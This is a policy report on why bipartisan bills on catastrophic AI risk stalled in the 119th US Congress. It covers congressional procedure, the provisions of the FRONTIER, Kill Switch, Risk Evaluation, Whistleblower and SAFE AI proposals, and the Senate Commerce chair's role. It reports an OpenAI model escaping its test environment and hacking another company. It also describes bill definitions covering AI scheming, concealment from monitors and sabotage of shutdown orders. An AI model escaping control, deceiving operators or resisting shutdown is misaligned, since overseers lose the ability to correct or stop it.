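# Why bipartisan bills on catastrophic AI risk stalled in the 119th US Congress

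## How does a bill pass the US Congress, and where can it stop?

In 2025 and 2026, Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress jointly proposed bills to set federal rules against catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence, the danger that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties or comparable damage. This could happen through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot correct or stop it. None of these bills had become law by December 5, 2026. Explanations for the failure include a committee chair's control of the agenda, White House opposition, industry money and lack of time. Most of them attribute the failure to particular people stopping the bills at a particular step, so evaluating them requires knowing the steps and how often bills fail when nobody is trying to stop them.

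Each Congress lasts two years. The 119th opened on January 3, 2025 and ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then dies, and its sponsor must reintroduce it and start over. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, the Senate and the White House, under President Donald Trump, throughout 2025 and 2026. Their House majority was so thin that the Speaker could at times lose only one Republican vote, or none, and still pass a party-line bill, according to Axios's *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). In the Senate they held 53 of 100 seats, against 45 Democrats and 2 independents, by the count in BillTrack50's *United States Stats*. Republicans lost both chambers in the November 2026 election, but they keep control through the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

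### From introduction to signature

Any member can introduce a bill without anyone's permission. It is then referred, or assigned, to a committee based on its subject. The House Speaker refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, on the advice of the chamber's parliamentarian, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The Senate almost always refers a bill only to the committee whose subject predominates. Referral therefore determines which chairs will handle the bill, and all chairs belong to the majority party.

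The committee may hold a hearing, at which invited witnesses comment on the bill, but a bill can advance without one. It normally cannot advance without a markup, the meeting at which the committee amends the bill and votes on whether to report it (send it to the full chamber). The chair decides whether to hold a markup and which text the members will work from. A chair who dislikes a bill can therefore stop it by leaving it off the agenda, without speaking or voting against it. Chairs also leave off many bills they don't oppose, because committees receive far more than they can handle, so outsiders cannot tell from a bill's absence whether the chair opposes it.

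A bill that the committee has reported goes onto a calendar, a list of bills the chamber may take up. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose from the list. They bring up most bills under suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. Leaders usually use this procedure for measures with broad support in both parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules*. For other bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority has nine seats to the minority's four, writes a special rule that sets the terms of debate. The House adopts that rule by majority vote and then votes on the bill. Leaders can stop a bill at this stage by never scheduling it. They can also lose control of the schedule. In November 2026, House Republican leaders cancelled a procedural vote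 on two of their own party's bills because 14 of their members were absent, as Rosenberg reported in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (2026).

Individual members have more power in the Senate than in the House. Under Senate rules, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so senators can keep a bill from a final vote by prolonging debate or threatening to (a filibuster). Ending debate over their objection requires cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate waits two days of session, and then three-fifths of all senators, usually 60, must vote for the motion. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which needs only a simple majority. To avoid these steps, the Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block by objecting. A senator who tells the leadership in advance that they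 intend to object has placed a "hold" on the bill, and the majority leader will often not request consent.

Budget measures can avoid the 60-vote requirement through a procedure called reconciliation. The large budget law of July 2025 passed this way, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Calendars, Final* records its Senate vote as 51 to 50. Safety rules for AI developers are hard to fit into a procedure meant for taxes and spending. For ordinary legislation, the majority needed votes from the other party even to keep the government open. The shutdown of autumn 2025 ended only after several Democratic senators voted with the Republicans, according to the ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs*.

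Both chambers must then approve the same text. The second chamber can accept the first chamber's bill, send back a changed version, or agree to a conference committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate a compromise. It can also do nothing, since no rule forces it to act. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so members usually try to accommodate the President's position before they pass a bill. If the President does nothing, the bill becomes law without a signature, except in certain cases where Congress has adjourned in the meantime. Presidential inaction can therefore kill a bill that reaches the White House in the last days of a Congress.

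### One bill, step by step

Take a Senate bill referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, as happened to the AI bill of Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. If somebody objects to it on the Senate floor, its sponsors need the following people and votes, in this order:

1. The committee's chair puts the bill on the agenda of a markup.
2. A majority of the committee votes to report it.
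3. The Senate majority leader agrees to spend floor time on it.
4. Sixty senators vote to end debate on whether to take the bill up, and a simple majority then votes to take it up.
5. Sixty senators vote to end debate on the bill itself, and a simple majority passes it.
6. House leaders bring the bill to the floor, usually after a House committee chair has agreed to move it.
7. The House passes it, either with two-thirds of those voting or with one majority for a special rule and another for the bill.
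8. If the House has changed the text, the Senate approves the new version, which can mean finding 60 votes again.
9. The President signs.

A bill can fail without a vote at four of these points: the committee chair, the majority leader, the House leadership and, in the closing days, the President. The number of cosponsors has no formal effect at any point on the list, and matters only to the extent that it persuades the people who control the agenda.

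With 53 Republicans in the Senate, reaching 60 votes required at least seven senators from outside the party. For a bill with sponsors on both sides, that may be easier than getting floor time. Two rounds of cloture can take up to 60 hours of consideration, plus the waiting days. The Senate was in session for about 664 hours from January through August 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), so one contested bill could take up 9% of eight months' floor time. Senators often give back part of the 30 hours allowed per round, so the total is usually lower. Still, a majority leader has to want a bill quite badly to give it that much time, which makes a lone senator's objection much more powerful than a single vote against the bill.

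### Ways round a committee chair

A chair's refusal is not always final. Sponsors have several ways round it, each with a price.

Unanimous consent is the fastest way around a committee. On December 3, 2024, the Senate discharged its Agriculture Committee from a bill on salt control in the Colorado River and passed the bill the same day, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024). But any senator can object, including the chair of the committee the sponsor is trying to bypass. The method suits bills that nobody opposes, and the sponsor of a contentious bill may have to weaken the text until no senator objects.

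A senator can also use procedural steps on the floor to place a new bill directly on the Senate calendar, so that it skips committee and the chair can't block it. The bill then has no hearing record or committee endorsement, and it joins a long queue. At the end of August 2026, 403 measures were waiting on the Senate calendar, according to the Congressional Record. The majority leader still has to call the bill up, and it still needs 60 votes if anyone objects.

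In the House, members can sign a discharge petition, which takes a measure away from a committee once 218 of them, a majority of the full House, have signed. Because the Republican majority was so small in this Congress, a united Democratic minority needed only a few Republican signatures. For example, in May 2026 a motion by Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, to force consideration of a bill on aid to Ukraine reached the House's Discharge Calendar (wtfvote.us, *What Happened in Congress on Wednesday?*, 2026). Majority-party members who sign take a risk, because they publicly defy the leaders they depend on for committee seats and floor time. A petition also has no force in the Senate.

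The remaining route is to attach the provision to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to pass every year. The usual choice is the annual defense authorization, and the version that Congress passed in December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages, according to The Fulcrum. Senate amendments generally need not concern the subject of the bill they amend, so a senator can in principle add an AI provision to a defense bill. Once the Senate votes for cloture, however, only amendments on the bill's subject are in order, and the House is stricter from the start. The sponsor also loses control of the provision to whoever negotiates the final text, and a chair who would not hold a markup can lobby those negotiators too. If the two chambers settle their differences in a conference committee, neither can amend the result to restore a provision that the negotiators dropped.

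Some lawmakers also proposed a select committee on AI, but only the existing committees mattered for individual bills in this Congress.

### How often bills pass

Very few bills become law. In the 118th Congress (2023 to 2025), the last complete one, 274 of roughly 16,100 did, or 1.7%. Each chamber numbers its bills in order of introduction, so the highest numbers give an approximate total. House numbers reached H.R. 10564, as the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) shows, and Senate numbers had reached S. 5567 by mid-December 2024, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Weekly Legislative Update* (2024). The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 public laws for the first session, and the National Archives list for the second session has another 240.

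By December 2, 2026, 149 of the 17,500 bills in the 119th Congress, about 0.9%, had become law, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). Another 87.3% had gone to a committee and had not left it. Only 71 bills had lost a floor vote in either chamber.

These rates need some adjustment before anyone applies them to an AI bill. They include laws that rename federal buildings or authorize commemorative coins, which DeSilver classes as ceremonial in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026). New duties for a powerful industry are surely harder to pass. The rates also miss some successes, because Congress now tends to bundle many proposals into one large package, as the Indiana Lawyer described in *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session*. A bill absorbed into such a package counts as a failure even though its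 content has become law. Members also introduce many bills that they do not expect to pass, so a serious bipartisan proposal should do better than average, though it is hard to say how much better.

A bill's failure to pass is weak evidence that opponents blocked it, even under generous assumptions about its chances without them. Suppose that a serious bipartisan bill with no powerful opponents had a 10% chance of becoming law, about six times the rate for bills in the 118th Congress, and that a bill with determined opponents had no chance. Failure would then be only about 1.1 times as likely with opponents as without them. Even if the unopposed bill had a 50% chance, failure would be only twice as likely with opponents. Learning why an AI bill failed requires more specific evidence, such as a committee chair's stated refusal to hold a markup, an objection on the Senate floor, a veto threat,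 or the removal of a provision during negotiations on the defense bill.

The 118th Congress passed half of its laws in roughly the last month of its term. By USAFacts' count, it had passed 137 laws at the same point in its term and finished with 274. The final weeks of 2026 could produce a similar rush. On November 30, however, Congress had less than three weeks of scheduled work left, and it still had to finish the defense bill and meet a December 11 deadline to avoid a government shutdown, as Political Wire relayed in *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026).

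In this report, a stalled bill is one that members introduced in the 119th Congress and that had not become law by December 5, 2026, either on its own or as part of another bill. The term applies whether a chair refused to take up the bill, it waited on a calendar, or everyone simply neglected it. A stalled bill could still pass until January 3, 2027. After that date, its sponsors would have to start over in a Congress where Democrats choose the committee chairs.

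## What would the catastrophic-risk bills have done, and how far did each get?

Members of the 119th Congress put forward five main bipartisan proposals on catastrophic AI risk. Sponsors introduced four as bills: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The fifth, the SAFE AI Act, was still a draft in early December 2026. The last recorded step for each of the four bills is referral to committee, so all were still waiting for a committee chair to schedule a markup.

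Similar ideas had appeared in the previous Congress. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal outlined a licensing system for AI developers in 2023, and a group led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, and Jack Reed, a Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024.

The proposals differ most in what a company must do before it releases a model. The requirements range from only keeping the government and the public informed to getting the government's approval.

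### Reporting and audits

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the lightest of the five bills because it regulates how companies treat their staff, not their models. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It would forbid employers from punishing workers who report an AI security flaw, a breach of federal law in AI development, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use confidentiality agreements to make workers waive these rights. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu,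 a California Democrat, introduced the House version, and each later led a broader bill of his own.

Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (text that lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill). The two released that draft on June 4, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

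FRONTIER has the most exact definition of catastrophic risk among these bills. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
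- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition requires a "single incident," a model that helped thousands of criminals commit small frauds could cause more than $1 billion in losses without meeting it.

A frontier model, for this bill, is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report with each new release, covering among other things the results of its risk assessments. Further duties depend on the developer's size over the previous three years:

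- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also hire an outside auditor every year and send the government regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization", which reports at least every six months.

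The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the company's handling of risk are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model is acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If a verifier simply multiplied probability by size, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. The bill's definition doesn't require more caution than that, though the regulations might well do so.

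A negative report from the verifier would not by itself stop a release. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, the verifier would have another week to judge whether the response was adequate, and the company would have to publish the report with sensitive material removed. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to it, but not for failing to make the corrections it recommends. However, the regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

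Developers would also have to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. These include theft of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the reports. Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day. The US Attorney General could sue to collect it, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

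### Compulsory government testing

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, relies on federal testers instead of the hired auditors in FRONTIER. It applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's size. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would set up a program to test these systems for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", and some of the testing would be classified. The testers would try to break a system's safeguards as a skilled attacker would.

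The bill's list of incidents includes loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. The list also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, so the testing program covers much more than catastrophic risk.

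A developer would have to take part in the program and give the department what it requested, which could include source code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system commercially without meeting these duties, and releasing an open-source model would count as deployment. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit.

This bar on deployment is weaker than it looks, because the bill sets no standard that a system has to meet and gives the Energy Department no power to refuse a release over poor test results. The department has to send the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer can then go ahead. However, the bill does not define "participate", so it is unclear whether a company could release a system while testing was still under way. A strict Secretary of Energy could probably use that ambiguity to delay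 a release.

The bill calls for proposals for broader federal action, but Congress would have to pass a second law to put any of them into effect. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on safety standards, certification and licensing, and would update it every year. The program would also draw up options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

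Hawley introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, with Blumenthal as the only original cosponsor. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee that day, and no later action is recorded.

### Shutdown orders

The AI Kill Switch Act is meant for cases where a system has already misbehaved. Lieu introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, a week after an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

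The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. The company must also offer the system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Such a company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down entirely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. Any of these counts as a covered incident if it happens outside structured testing:

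- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the pursuit of a goal that neither developer nor operator intended

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Defying an order could cost up to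 $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

FRONTIER contains a shutdown power too. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeys could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill would also make this procedure the only legal way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have constrained the executive branch, which in June 2026 had used export controls to block access to new Anthropic models for a time, as Roll Call recounted.

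The two powers have different triggers, as the OpenAI escape shows. If both bills had been in force that week, FRONTIER would probably have given OpenAI 72 hours to report a loss of control, a term the bill does not define. The Commerce Department could have suspended the model only if it also believed the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Kill Switch Act would have given OpenAI 15 days to report. Homeland Security could have ordered a response before any damage occurred, because the bill counts a model's pursuit of an unintended goal as an incident.

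But OpenAI would have had two arguments against such an order. First, the escape began in a test, and the bill excludes structured testing. That exclusion presumably ends once a model has left the controlled environment, but a court might have had to decide that. Second, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so a model that OpenAI had not yet released might not have been covered at all. FRONTIER, by contrast, expressly covers internal use. S. 2938 does not require incident reports, and would have helped only if federal testers had noticed the model's tendencies beforehand.

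### Federal standards and approval before release

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, 2026. They said the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released a full discussion draft on December 2, which Beyer announced in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

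The draft goes beyond all four introduced bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require human oversight of AI research and limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues read the draft as letting the center effectively ban fully automated AI research.

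Only a licensing system is stricter than a power to block releases. The MONITOR Act, which Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the same period without a Republican partner, would require companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model. The SAFE draft seems to let a company release a model that meets the standards unless the Secretary steps in. The difference matters most when the government is slow or short of staff, because a release that the agency hasn't acted on would be stopped under a licence requirement but allowed under a power to block. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would have overridden state laws.

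The table below compares the five bipartisan proposals. For the FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts, it lists the House committee that normally handles each bill's subject. Cosponsor numbers are as of introduction.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Grassley (R), Coons (D) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
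| Harm addressed | Retaliation against staff who report AI dangers | Loss of control, weaponization, infrastructure failure, harm to jobs and liberties | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Resisting shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security |
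| Who is covered | Employers of AI workers | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Companies earning $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing | Frontier developers |
| Main duty | Do not retaliate | Submit to federal testing | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, undergo audits | Be able to shut the system down | Meet federal safety standards |
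| Enforcer | Labor Department, courts | Energy Department | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Homeland Security Department | Commerce Department |
| Effect on state AI laws | No preemption | No preemption | Bars new state duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No preemption | Federal floor; states may go further |
| Committee | Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Senate Commerce | House Energy and Commerce | House Homeland Security | None yet |
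| Cosponsors | 3 D, 2 R | 1 D | 5, including Trahan (D) and Franklin (R) | 1 R | Not introduced |
| Furthest stage, December 2026 | Introduced May 15, 2025 | Referred September 29, 2025 | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Discussion draft, December 2, 2026 |

A federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same subject, while a federal floor lets states set stricter rules. FRONTIER is the only one of the five bills that would preempt state rules. Trahan dropped that provision in a revised version in November 2026, which did not have Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

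### Objections on the merits

Many objections to these bills concern who would be covered. Both S. 2938 and FRONTIER use computing power as a proxy for danger, which becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more out of each operation. If a company could build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, it could stay below 10^26 operations and have no obligations under either bill. The sponsors evidently foresaw such changes but gave the agencies little power to respond. Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it.

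The Kill Switch Act handles this somewhat better, because Homeland Security must update the Act's definitions every year. But its starting threshold is set in dollars, so if the price of cloud computing halves, a system needs twice as much computing to cross the $100 million line.

S. 2938 can also reach too far. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A small firm that adapted a large open model for its customers could have the same duties as the model's maker and face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day for violating them. The bill's definition of loss of control also covers a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which describes plenty of ordinary software faults. The breadth of this second definition matters less, because it affects only what the Energy Department tests for, and such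 a fault does not itself trigger a penalty.

Obernolte and his cosponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, responded to the concern about small companies by pointing to FRONTIER's tiers. Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", and Franklin said it applies to only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's text mostly supports their claims, since the framework and audit duties start only at $1 billion in AI spending over three years, which few companies reach.

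Another objection is that regulation would come before anyone knows which rules work. S. 2938 addresses this well, since its stated purpose is to give Congress test data for writing later rules. But companies would have to give the Energy Department access to their most valuable secrets. If the department held the weights of every leading American model, a single theft could be worse than a theft from any one company. The bill provides for classified testing but contains no specific security requirements for stored weights.

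FRONTIER avoids that danger by leaving the inspections to private organizations, but this creates a conflict of interest, because the developer chooses its verifier and a verifier that finds fault may lose the next contract. FRONTIER also gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes they fail to foresee, except in cases of willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. The main protection is the license. The Under Secretary must check that a verifier is independent of the industry, and must revoke its license if models it has verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful if the Under Secretary is willing to use this power. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy made the general case for outside review, saying that companies "ought to be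 able to show they've done their homework" before wide release.

Emergency powers raise the opposite worry, that the government would do too much. A shutdown order could disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies, which may depend on the model by then, and a cabinet secretary could use one to punish a company that the President dislikes. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses the risk of disruption. It would require Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and it includes milder steps such as slowing a system down or switching users to an earlier version.

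The bill's main protection against political misuse is review by the appeals court, which comes only after the order has taken effect. FRONTIER has stronger protections on paper, since the Commerce Department must prove its case at a hearing. But a company normally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it. A company could therefore lose several weeks of business to an order that a judge later found unlawful.

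Lieu replied in *AI already too powerful* that the government already shuts down models and does it badly. Without a law, he argued, officials had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His argument is persuasive on the need for a procedure but less so for his own bill, which would still let the government use export controls. FRONTIER would forbid using them for imminent catastrophic risks. Moran said in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that AI should keep advancing and that "stewardship" means keeping the ability to control it.

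A kill switch also cannot stop copies that other people are running. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and an order to the developer does not affect those copies. A company that only publishes weights, and offers no hosted service, may not be covered. Homeland Security must consider how a company releases its weights when it updates the definitions, but new definitions would not recover weights that people have already downloaded.

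Supporters of strict rules complained most about delay. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues called its biggest problem given the pace of AI progress. FRONTIER is hardly faster. If it had become law the day it was introduced, companies would have had until July 2027 to publish their frameworks. The licensing rules for verifiers would have been due in January 2027, and developers would have had a year from the first license to hire a verifier, so compulsory verification would have started in January 2028 at the earliest. The emergency powers in both proposals would be available almost at once, so the government could halt a model long before it had a regular system for identifying dangerous ones. Beyer said in November that Congress had to act swiftly and also "get it right", and that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

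Some safety advocates would have preferred no bill to one that overrode state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) judged the June draft behind FRONTIER the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted state laws so broadly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

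## Did the Senate Commerce Committee block them?

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, so he decided whether the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would get a markup, and it did not get one. Cruz's record on AI rules gives some support to the simplest explanation for the stall, which is a hostile chairman. But he also spent part of 2026 negotiating a catastrophic-risk bill himself, and the other three introduced bills went to other committees.

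### One supporter among 28 members

The referral of S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee looks routine, even though the bill gives its testing work to the Department of Energy, which a different Senate committee oversees. The Senate refers a bill by its main subject, not by the agency that would carry it out. S. 2938's central rule bars companies from deploying advanced AI in interstate or foreign commerce unless they take part in the testing program. The Commerce Committee handles interstate commerce, science and technology policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). Nothing suggests that anyone steered the bill to Cruz to kill it.

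Fourteen months later, the bill had received neither a hearing nor a markup. The U.S. Congress record of S. 2938 lists the referral of September 29, 2025 as its only action. It also lists only one cosponsor from the 28-member committee, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who signed on in March 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal do not sit on the committee, which probably hurt the bill. Cruz has said that when he became chairman in 2025, he visited the office of every committee member, including Democrats, to ask which bills they wanted to move. The sponsors of S. 2938 would not have been included.

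Blackburn's support could have changed this, because she chairs one of the committee's subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that she might now have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition could still stop it. No markup followed. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), by June Blackburn was working with the White House on her own package on children's safety, copyright and related subjects. She may therefore not have used much of her influence on S. 2938.

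None of this proves that Cruz blocked the bill. Most bills never leave committee, and a bill with only one supporter on the committee would normally stall even under a neutral chairman.

### Cruz's record

Cruz was not neutral, however. In July 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and he was the committee's senior Republican, he filed dozens of amendments to a group of AI bills the committee was preparing to vote on, enough to take up hours of the meeting, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One amendment would have replaced the text of the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law, with a 10-year moratorium on the AI regulations in President Joe Biden's executive order.

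The committee published his statement at that markup as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, but in it Cruz accepted that Congress could guard against some AI risks now, and he named cybersecurity vulnerabilities. His model for a good AI law was the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. He wrote it with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, to combat fake explicit images of real people. He said that, unlike many of the other AI bills before the committee, it was "a tailored solution to a real problem".

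As chairman, Cruz set out his own program on September 10, 2025, less than three weeks before Hawley introduced S. 2938. One of its five pillars was to "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the SANDBOX Act as the core of the program. According to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*, Cruz introduced that bill the same month and vowed to revive a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

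A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules while officials watch the results. The SANDBOX Act would let AI companies get temporary waivers from existing regulations. A representative of an industry group whose members include Google told Roll Call that "decades-old rules" can block AI products for no good reason, and that the waivers would come with explicit protections for health and public safety. Companies would have to notify the program of incidents that harm people's health or safety, or the economy.

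That last duty resembles the incident reports in the FRONTIER Act, but otherwise the SANDBOX Act would suspend existing conditions, while S. 2938 would add a new one for releasing an advanced model. Cruz, the committee's chairman, had just introduced the SANDBOX Act, so he had an obvious reason to leave S. 2938 off the agenda.

Cruz does not appear to have refused S. 2938 in public, but he did state a general test for AI bills. In June 2026, he told Politico that his next AI markup would be for bills with "a real chance of passing into law", and that he would choose them after reviewing where the parties could agree (reported in Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). S. 2938 had sponsors from both parties, but a chairman can use a test like this to avoid bills he dislikes, because he decides what counts as agreement.

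But Cruz also had a practical reason to want Democrats on board. A Senate committee can report a bill only when a majority of its members are physically present. That means 15 of the Commerce Committee's 28 members, and the committee has exactly 15 Republicans. If one Republican is missing, Democrats can stop the vote by staying away, as they did in 2026. Cruz had scheduled nine bipartisan bills, on subjects from satellites to quantum computing, and in *Cruz: Democrats Block Bipartisan Committee Initiatives* he complained that the Democrats who wrote them had boycotted the meeting. By his account, the dispute began when Senator Tammy Duckworth asked him at a day's notice to add a bill and then prepared 50 amendments to slow the meeting. Cruz had used much the same tactic in 2024.

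### The draft Cruz was negotiating

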